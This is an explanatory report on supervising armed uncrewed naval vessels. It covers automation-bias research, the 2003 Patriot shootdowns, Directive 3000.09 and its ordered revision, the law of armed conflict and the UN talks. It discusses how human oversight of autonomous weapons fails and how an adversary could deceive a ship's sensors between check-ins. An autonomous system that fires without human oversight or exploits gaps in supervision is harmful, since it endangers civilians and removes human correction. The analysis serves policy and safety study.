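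A supervisor also uses part of the decision window to catch up on the ship's situation. In the pirate case from the section on links, the supervisor had 15 minutes and took 3 to respond. If catching up and replying takes 10 minutes instead, the chance of a timely answer with contact every two hours falls from 10 to about 4 per cent. An alert channel that is always available lets the supervisor answer one ship in time, but if two ships send alerts at once, the second gets its answer after 20 minutes, 5 minutes too late.

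Cummings and Mitchell could not measure the time people spent reorienting themselves, because their software recorded when someone selected an aircraft but not when that person understood its situation. A military log of clicks and messages has the same limitation. It can show that a supervisor opened a report and approved a pursuit 40 seconds later, but not whether the supervisor had understood the report.

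### Automation bias

A supervisor who is short of time or information can take the shortcut of accepting the machine's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to do this without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Relying on the software is sensible if it is right more often than the person, but it is hard to recognise when it is wrong.

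Horowitz and Kahn tested how people rely on AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on people's confidence in themselves and in the system.

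The size and spread of the sample make this stronger evidence about people in general than a laboratory study of a dozen students. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not trained crews. Their knowledge of AI was also not randomly assigned, and people who choose to learn about AI may be more careful in other ways. The result still suggests that a short familiarisation course could leave operators at the worst point on the curve, where they know enough to trust the system but too little to see when they should doubt it.

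### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot can classify objects on its radar and recommend or carry out an attack while its crew watches from a console. The crews were at their posts and did not rely on a satellite link, so these cases show that supervision can fail even when contact with the machine is continuous.

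On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The events unfolded as follows:

1. A Patriot battery detected the aircraft descending towards it.
2. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the criteria for one.
3. The crew interrogated the object electronically to check whether it was friendly, and received no reply.
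4. Believing that their battery was under attack, the crew fired. Both men in the Tornado died.

The British inquiry found several causes. The system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery also lacked some identification codes, and its full communications equipment hadn't arrived, which limited its access to what other units could see.

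The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to wait, but little on their displays or in their training gave them a reason to. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on recognising general threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

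The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and destroyed it without hurting anyone.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), operators had become more cautious after the Tornado and were keeping their launchers on standby. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare for a decision. But the system was still in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the people involved misunderstood which decisions they had left to the machine.

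A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach made some sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would have no time to consider each target. But in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were flying. By the task force's count, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

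Those numbers make false alarms a serious problem even for very accurate software. A system that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew told that the system was 99.99 per cent accurate would probably not expect that.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, criticised crews' uncritical trust in the system. His criticism is fair, but more distrust alone would not have helped much. In the Tornado case, doubting the classification for a minute without further information would have risked the lives of the battery's own soldiers. The crew needed a better reason to doubt it, such as a display showing which criteria the track had met and how narrowly.

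### What might help

Regular alerts, the simplest remedy for inattention, did little in the one direct test in this line of research. In 2012, Mkrtchyan and colleagues had nine students each complete two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that prompted them to pay attention and one without. The chimes made no significant difference to scores or attention. Some participants found them confusing because the chimes rang when they were already watching the screen.

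The researchers acknowledge that most of these students had little need of a prompt, which weakens the test. The students were distracted for only 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with 44 per cent in the earlier experiment. The most distracted person seemed to follow the rhythm of the chimes and scored above the average for that session. One person's result can't establish that alerts work, but they may be worth trying on people who have trouble concentrating.

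Alerts triggered by events should be more useful than alerts sent on a schedule, if the software picks the right events. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of security software that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, and in a windstorm shows only waving trees. Similarly, a ship with a faulty sensor could keep a naval supervisor from noticing that another ship is following the wrong vessel.

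An explanation could help the supervisor catch up faster if it covered what changed since the last contact, why the ship called and what it will do if nobody answers. But Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Their participants were judging texts and answering exam questions, not identifying aircraft, but the result is a reason to prefer explanations that also show the evidence against a recommendation.

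Workload limits have better support, at least as a way to avoid overload. Planners can cap the number of vehicles so that a supervisor is busy less than 70 per cent of the time, and have a second person ready to help when several vehicles need attention at once. The 70 per cent figure is based on where performance fell in simulations, so a navy would need to check it against its own tasks. It should also apply the limit to the busiest hour rather than the average, because a supervisor who is busy 10 per cent of the time over a week may still face five emergencies in one evening.

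Limiting the number of vehicles per person doesn't prevent boredom, and may make it worse. Mary Cummings, who led the MIT research, told MIT News that occasional busywork or distraction might keep operators alert. She also found that conscientiousness was common among the top performers, which suggests selecting operators for it. But she warned that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon. In an armed service, that hesitation could be a fault, or it could be part of the reason for having a human supervisor.

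Training can reduce automation bias if it includes the machine's mistakes. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Students who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more carefully, although this did not completely remove the bias. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had practised recognising threats far more than recognising false alarms, which supports the same approach.

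Rehearsing takeovers is probably the most promising remedy and the one with the least direct evidence from sparse supervision. Airlines already make pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators, because skills fade when people seldom use them. The crews of the Navy's Pacific prototypes practised passing control between stations, but handing over a ship that is working normally is much easier than taking over one in trouble. A better rehearsal would give a supervisor, after six quiet hours, a short report containing an error that the software hasn't flagged, and measure whether the supervisor finds it before the time to decide runs out.

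### From simulations to operations

The numbers from these experiments apply less well to real operations than the reasons behind them, so a figure such as the 264-second waiting time shouldn't be used to plan naval staffing. Most participants were young, had a few hours of training or less and controlled identical simulated vehicles. Professional crews should know their equipment better, but they also work longer shifts, supervise several types of vehicle and face an enemy who chooses when to act. Cummings and Mitchell ran their simulation several times faster than real time, which kept people busier than they would be for most of a real mission.

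Supervisors at sea will probably also fail to notice problems, need time to catch up, and rely too heavily on the software's advice. These failures appeared in different tasks, and two of the three also played a part in the Patriot shootdowns, where trained soldiers had strong reasons to get the decision right. The failures may well be worse in real operations, because a supervisor might go months without seeing the software make a serious mistake.

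Trials at sea can produce impressive fan-out figures if people ignore all this. In the Navy's 2026 trials, a medium vessel had to run for about 26 hours on one input. If the next input took 15 minutes, the formula would give a fan-out of about 105 vessels per console. The arithmetic would be correct for vessels on a calm passage that never all needed help at once, but it would not show whether one person could judge even two simultaneous requests to follow a submarine.

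## What do the rules require of people who order the use of force?

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on weapons that select their own targets, does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise or how long those vehicles may go without contact. The directive, reissued in January 2023, covers how the armed services design, test, approve and use such weapons. The law of armed conflict adds duties for anyone who orders an attack, whatever their country's policy.

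The directive sets out how a military service can get an autonomous weapon approved. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require that a human always be in the loop, though people often say it does one or the other. The phrase "in the loop" appears in neither its policy section nor its definitions.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them. It doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called the term flexible and argued that no fixed level suits every situation.

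Some flexibility is sensible, since a gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile leaves less room for judgement than a ship that has followed a submarine all day. But the flexibility also means that nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether a six-hour contact interval complies. An officer may exercise judgement beforehand, rather than at the moment of firing, by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target.

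The provision on time and area is more specific. It requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operators intend. If the weapon can't do that, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

The commander's intentions set these limits. One officer might authorise attacks within ten square miles for 20 minutes, and another might authorise them for ten days across the 3,600-square-mile patrol area in the earlier example. A weapon that stayed inside its limits would satisfy the provision in both cases, although the second order exposes far more civilian vessels to a mistake. A reviewer who thought the second order too broad would have to rely on another provision, such as the one on risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

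Testing must be realistic and include an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. For a ship that relies on a satellite link, those countermeasures should include jamming. The published accounts of the naval trials described earlier don't mention jamming, though those trials mostly tested navigation, not weapons. If the software changes after the first operational tests, testers must check that the change hasn't weakened any critical safety feature.

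The directive also requires the operator's display and controls to make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It has no rule on how recent the feedback must be, so a display could clearly show a supervisor what a ship was doing five hours ago.

### Who has to approve a weapon

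Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They check that it meets the provisions on human judgement, time, area and testing, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

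The deputy secretary can waive this process in cases of urgent military need. The basic duties to test the weapon and allow for human judgement still apply, but the waiver removes the officials' check on whether they have been fulfilled.

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks
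- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment

The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. It isn't obvious how this applies to a crewed speedboat. The exemption for crewed platforms also covers "networked" defence. An uncrewed ship carrying interceptor missiles could therefore help defend a nearby aircraft carrier without a senior review, provided an operator supervised the missiles.

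Sparse supervision makes it doubtful that an uncrewed ship defending itself qualifies for the third exemption, which it otherwise seems to fit. By definition, the operators of a supervised weapon can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Suppose the ship detects an attack boat 5 nautical miles away, approaching at 40 knots and due to arrive in 7.5 minutes. If the supervisor has contact every six hours and needs 3 minutes to respond, the earlier formula gives the chance of a timely answer as (7.5 − 3)/360, or roughly 1 per cent.

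The definition can be read as concerning only what the weapon's design allows, so that a ship with a working stop command qualifies as supervised even if its link is usually silent. That reading would make "supervised" almost meaningless, because a navy could then skip the review for a weapon that nobody was in a position to stop.

The directive doesn't cover some systems, including unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and mines. The exclusion of mines matters for Orca and the Hammerhead mines described earlier. A Hammerhead selects its own target in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but the directive's requirements don't apply to it if the Pentagon classes it as a mine.

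### When communications fail

The 2012 edition of the directive explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

The 2023 text doesn't contain that sentence and instead relies on three more general provisions. A weapon that can't keep to its commander's limits must end the engagement or get more input, and if the link is down, it can only end the engagement. The directive also lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to make failures unlikely and limit their consequences. It adds that this doesn't mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never engaging.

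The third provision sets a condition on the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. If a ship normally fires only at targets that a person has selected, but is designed to select its own when the link fails, it has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. The 2012 edition prohibited that design for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, but under the 2023 edition officials can approve it.

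Under these rules, a ship that loses contact may still attack a target that a supervisor selected beforehand.

### One ship in three states

The directive's requirements for the ship in the hypothetical patrol, which goes six hours between contacts, would depend greatly on what the ship carries and who selects the targets.

| State of the ship | Class under the directive | Senior review | May it attack between contacts? |
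|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Outside the directive | No | It has no weapons |
| Armed, a person selects the targets | Semi-autonomous weapon system | No, if it has no autonomous mode | Yes, but only the selected targets |
| Armed, the ship selects the targets | Autonomous weapon system | Twice, unless an exemption or waiver applies | Yes, within the approved limits |

As long as the ship is unarmed, the directive would allow it to spend all ten days out of contact. The collision regulations and the navy's safety rules would still apply.

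The navy then installs missiles, which could take less than a day in port because the planned medium vessels will carry standard containers. At the 06:00 contact, the supervisor selects three hostile patrol boats travelling together. Under the directive, a particular flotilla counts as a "specific target group", so the ship is a semi-autonomous weapon system. Its software may track the boats, rank them and choose when to fire. The directive sets no deadline between selection and attack, so the ship may fire at 11:00, an hour before the next contact.

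Changing a few words of the order would change how the directive classifies the ship. If the supervisor authorises attacks on "any patrol boat of that type", no person has selected a specific target, because the directive's definition of a target group expressly excludes a general class or type of target. The ship is then an autonomous weapon system, even if its missiles and software are the same. It needs both senior reviews unless the navy uses it only for supervised defence. The same applies to a ship that has a mode for attacking this way, even if the navy usually leaves that mode switched off.

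Approval is also limited in scope. If officials approve the ship for open ocean and the navy later wants to use it in a crowded strait, the change is probably substantial enough to require a new review. Outsiders have little chance of checking whether that review takes place. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as disclosing little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

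### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The stated reasons were the rapid development of AI and the need for AI systems to respect the chain of command.

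News searches on 4 December 2026 found no updated text and no report that the Pentagon had issued one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished the update without publicity, in which case its changes are unknown. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

The memorandum indicates only in general terms what the administration wants. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. Sparse supervision could meet this definition if the next scheduled contact were soon enough, but not if "as needed" meant within minutes. The memorandum criticises rival countries for using AI with little regard for human oversight,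 but does not itself require human judgement in the use of force.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how changes to the directive might endanger US troops, allies and civilians. He also asked what would prevent friendly fire, and whether the group responsible for autonomous warfare had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

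His most original argument was that an adversary would have a reason to make a US autonomous weapon kill civilians in an allied host country, because that country might then withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. The adversary could do this by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. A sparsely supervised ship would be a tempting target, since an enemy could deceive its sensors just after a check-in and have hours before a person noticed.

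Critics also disagree about how much of the directive needs to change. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

### "A human is always in the loop"

That June, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was responding to questions about a new edition of the military's doctrine on choosing targets, which the Pentagon had approved in April without announcing it.

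By contrast, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg story, the doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It also raises the possibility that the speed of future wars will require completely autonomous systems.

The official's assurance and the doctrine are consistent if the official was describing the present and the doctrine was describing the future. But whether the assurance is true depends on what counts as a "critical operational decision" and as "AI". American warships already carry guns that, in automatic mode, select and shoot at incoming missiles. The assurance is true of these guns only if the Pentagon doesn't count their older, conventionally programmed software as AI.

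An assurance to a journalist is also much weaker than a directive, because it doesn't bind commanders and the Pentagon can stop giving it at any time. Weapon designers have to follow Directive 3000.09, which permits more than the official's statement suggests.

### What Congress might add

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, which the Pentagon couldn't then revise by itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put such provisions into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lists what a weapon system would need:

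- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an engagement
- a fail-safe that enables manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic used to select targets
- compliance with international law and the rules of engagement

A sparsely supervised ship could meet the record-keeping requirement most easily, because it can store its logs and send them later. The requirements for intervention and manual control would be much harder to meet. If people must be able to intervene at any moment, a navy breaks the law by allowing an armed ship to attack during six hours without contact. If the ship only needs equipment that allows intervention when the link works, almost any uncrewed ship complies. The navy would want to know which interpretation applied before buying dozens of these ships.

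The committee would also write the existing review process into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Alongside these controls, its draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the wording came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

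The provisions had not become law by early December. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. On 22 July the House passed its own version of the defence bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 17 November, says staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise.

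If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. That might only delay the human-judgement provisions, since Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. But the outcome is hard to predict because the defence bill is now linked to a spending dispute. Senator Tim Kaine expects the two to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

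The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could affect oversight through testing. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the office planning the command can already influence testing priorities, and has orders to try a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The Pentagon's independent testing office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Fast testing isn't necessarily bad, but it would be risky to give more influence over tests to an office whose success depends on getting drones into service while cutting the office whose job is to find their faults.

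### British and Chinese policy

The UK Ministry of Defence stated in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) that weapons that identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". In practice, this may differ little from the American policy, despite the stricter-sounding wording, because the British policy accepts that involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A British officer could therefore argue that choosing a patrol area and a type of target before departure is enough. The UK also said that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, a commitment that is easier to keep if setting the limits counts as human involvement.

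China announced in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under its very narrow definition, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control for its entire task, be impossible to stop once started, have indiscriminate effects, and be able to learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little under the ban.

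A Chinese paper for the UN talks in 2022 added a category of acceptable autonomous weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but they must remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A ship that selects its own targets between six-hourly contacts fails that condition, because nobody can suspend it until the supervisor's next contact. But it isn't impossible to stop, so it falls between China's two categories. Outsiders can't check China's published policy against its practice, because the Chinese navy has disclosed almost nothing about how people supervise its uncrewed vessels.

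### Distinction: is this still the right target?

National policies differ, but the basic rules of the law of armed conflict apply to all of these countries. The most detailed version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding. The San Remo Manual (1994), written by experts, restates similar rules for war at sea.

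According to the Pentagon's law of war manual, the rules on attacks apply to people rather than weapons, so the person who uses a weapon must make sure that the attack is lawful. That is harder if the person doesn't know what the weapon will do. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

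The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objects. At sea, a patrol boat that a supervisor identified correctly at 06:00 can be hard to find again by noon. If it can travel at 20 knots, it could by then be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of its earlier position. The area it could be in grows with the square of the time, so it is 36 times as large after six hours as after one.

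Suppose, using invented figures, that there is one civilian vessel per 100 square nautical miles and that the ship's software mistakes one civilian vessel in 1,000 for the boat. If the ship and its drones examine every vessel in the circle, the risk grows as follows.

| Time since the boat was last seen | Area to search (square nautical miles) | Civilian vessels in it | Chance of at least one false match |
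|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,300 | 13 | 1% |
| 3 hours | 11,300 | 113 | 11% |
| 6 hours | 45,200 | 452 | 36% |

This estimate is pessimistic because the ship might find the right boat early and stop searching. If the ship has kept the boat on radar the whole time, it doesn't need to search, and the problem largely disappears. The delay that matters for distinction is therefore the time since someone or something last had the target in view, which may be much shorter than the time since a person last had contact with the ship.

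It is unlawful to attack people who have clearly surrendered, but continuous radar tracking can't show whether a boat's crew has raised a white flag. The ship would need cameras, software that recognises the various forms of surrender, and an instruction to stop attacking when it detects one.

### Proportionality: is the attack still worth the harm?

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the expected harm and the anticipated advantage can change between contacts.

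At 06:00 the patrol boat is alone and heading for a convoy of troop ships. By 11:00 it is beside a ferry, so attacking it would be expected to cause more harm to civilians. The convoy has also reached port, so sinking the boat would bring less military advantage. An attack that was easy to justify at 06:00 may therefore be unlawful at 11:00.

Software can deal with part of this. The supervisor could forbid the ship to fire if any other vessel is within a mile of the target. That rule is cruder than the legal test, because it treats a ferry with 400 passengers the same as an empty barge, but it errs on the side of caution. The military advantage is harder to program because it depends on events the ship's sensors can't detect, such as the convoy's arrival in a port 200 miles away. Without an update, the ship will act on the value the target had five hours earlier.

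An expiring permission, as described earlier, can reduce the problem. If the convoy is expected at 10:00, the permission to attack can expire then. This works only for changes that the supervisor can predict.

### Precautions: could somebody have stopped it?

People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. Sparse supervision affects this second duty most directly, because a supervisor may receive a report at 09:00 that a targeted patrol boat has picked up shipwrecked civilians, but be unable to contact the autonomous ship until noon.

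Whether that breaks the law depends largely on the word "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances at the time. If an enemy has jammed the link, cancelling the attack isn't feasible. The navy's argument that it couldn't cancel is much weaker if it chose a six-hour interval to save money on staff and satellite time, because more frequent contact was practicable when it planned the mission. It would be strange if a commander could escape the duty to cancel an attack by arranging not to receive updates.

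The commander's duties depend on when the attack begins, which is disputed. If it begins when the commander activates the weapon, the commander has to assess distinction and proportionality once, for everything the ship might do over ten days and 3,600 square miles. That is nearly impossible in busy waters, though it might be reasonable in an area that civilian ships have left. If each shot is a separate attack, somebody should assess each one, but nobody is available to do so between check-ins with the ship. On either view, the order is easier to defend if the area is small, the period is short and the permitted targets are easy to recognise.

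The Second Geneva Convention also requires the parties to take all possible measures after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. A ship with no crew can't pull anyone from the water. It could drop life rafts and report the position, but if it must keep radio silence, survivors could wait for hours before anyone knew about them. Submarines have long had a similar difficulty, but a submarine's captain can decide to break silence, whereas on a crewless ship somebody has to make that decision before it sails.

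### The UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it difficult to follow the rules that protect civilians. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The restrictions it has proposed since 2021 include limits on targets, duration and area, and enough supervision for people to intervene in time.

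Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has produced successive drafts of a possible agreement. The drafts that circulated in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the United States' preferred word, "judgement", with campaigners' preferred word, "control". The drafts linked this requirement to limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of use. Whether a ten-day patrol by an armed autonomous ship complied would depend on how strict those limits were.

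Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a binding one. Around 100 countries favour binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

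The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or take another legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

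Nakamitsu has a point, because after more than ten years of discussion the experts now have a mandate to write something specific. But the countries that opposed binding rules include some of the leading developers of these weapons, and they can block the next decision as easily as they blocked the last one. Shipbuilding is also moving faster than the talks. The US Navy expects the first of its 30 new medium vessels before the end of September 2027, more than a year before the expert group's mandate runs out.

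## Does judgement exercised in advance count as human control?

National policies and the UN drafts call for human judgement or control over attacks, but they do not rule out a person exercising it hours before a weapon fires. A hypothetical case can test whether such early involvement is enough.

Two countries are at war. At 18:00 a naval commander sends an uncrewed ship to patrol a square of sea, 20 nautical miles on each side, until 06:00. The ship may attack only frigates of one named enemy class. An aerial survey has just found no civilian vessels in or near the square. The ship can exchange messages with a supervisor ashore every two hours, starting at 20:00. At 22:50 its software classifies a vessel as one of the frigates, and at 23:10 the ship fires.

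A person chose which class of target could be attacked, where, and during which hours, but nobody chose this particular frigate. The last chance to change the order was at 22:00, and nobody ashore will learn of the attack until midnight.

Much of the debate about such cases uses the phrase "meaningful human control", a proposed standard for human involvement in the use of force. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, observed that the phrase was widely supported although nobody knew what it meant. Drawing on earlier surveys, Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions tend to share: trained and informed operators, an effective way to intervene, a predictable weapon, and a system of accountability. Most of the disagreement is about intervention, the only element that has to be available while the ship is at sea. A navy can provide the other three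 before the patrol begins.

### Control before departure

The case for advance judgement starts from how armed forces already attack. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on a blog run by the ICRC, follows the pilot of a crewed F-16 on a mission to bomb a military compound. (The post gives her views, not the ICRC's.) It is a cloudy night with heavy rain, and the attack goes like this:

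1. Before take-off, staff approve the target, estimate the harm to civilians and recommend which bombs to use.
2. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, but typically can't see it through the cloud.
3. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch.
4. The bombs steer themselves to the coordinates using GPS.

Most of the human control over the attack is exercised outside the cockpit. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or assess whether the attack is lawful. Ekelhof, who drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, concludes that control is "distributed" among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and impose restrictions.

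Her example is good evidence that having a person present at the moment of attack adds little by itself. It is weaker support for the patrol, because the staff in her example had examined that particular compound. Before a patrol, staff can examine a class of ship and an area, but not the specific frigate that appears at 22:50.

Distributed control also depends on every stage being carried out. Human Rights Watch, in its review of the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the directive's senior review. Asked again in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. If much of the control over the patrol consists of reviews and tests, outsiders need a way to check whether they took place.

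In a 2015 primer, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three requirements for meaningful human control. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design, its testing and the operators' training must allow effective control. None of these explicitly requires a link to the weapon after launch. The patrol could meet the first and third requirements, but the second is harder to meet because the context may have changed between 18:00 and 23:10.

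Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* objects to a similar requirement, arguing that the law of armed conflict already requires this information. If that is right, part of "meaningful human control" just means using a weapon lawfully, and the patrol needs no separate test on that point.

### Mission orders and advance directives

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", which would extend mission command to machines. Their strongest argument is that constant human intervention needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam.

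In their worked example, which is fictional, a commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital and orders it to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after learning of it.

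Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, which is reasonable for a rescue, since waiting might have killed the soldier. On the patrol, similar behaviour could lead the ship to follow a frigate out of the square, sink it and report the attack at midnight. The commander could then approve the attack but could not undo it. The example supports delegation, but it also shows why a commander shouldn't rely on limits that a machine may relax when it loses contact.

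Another weakness of the comparison with human subordinates is that delegating to an officer moves human judgement to the scene, while the autonomous patrol has no human there. A submarine captain under mission orders may be out of contact for days but still judges the particular ship before firing.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical paper about software agents rather than weapons, explains why a supervisor has to make the reasons behind an order explicit beforehand when the order goes to a machine. A manager can ask a human subordinate whether they see why a task matters and correct a misunderstanding, and the subordinate has already absorbed much of the organisation's purpose through training and experience. A supervisor can't count on either with a machine.

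Sea mines are a closer precedent than human subordinates, because nobody judges the particular ship that sets one off. States have accepted mines within limits. The Hague Convention of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Twelve hours is a long time by that standard, although the patrol ship can tell a frigate from a ferry, which a contact mine can't do.

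The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from Devitt's (2023) chapter of that name. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. For a slow mission such as the patrol, they would speed up the simulation so that people could follow the decisions made over a long night of mostly empty sea.

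The directive would cover the authorised missions, the conditions they assume, the commander's tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the ship must keep. It would also have to cover inaction, such as when the ship should stay hidden instead of helping a stranded vessel.

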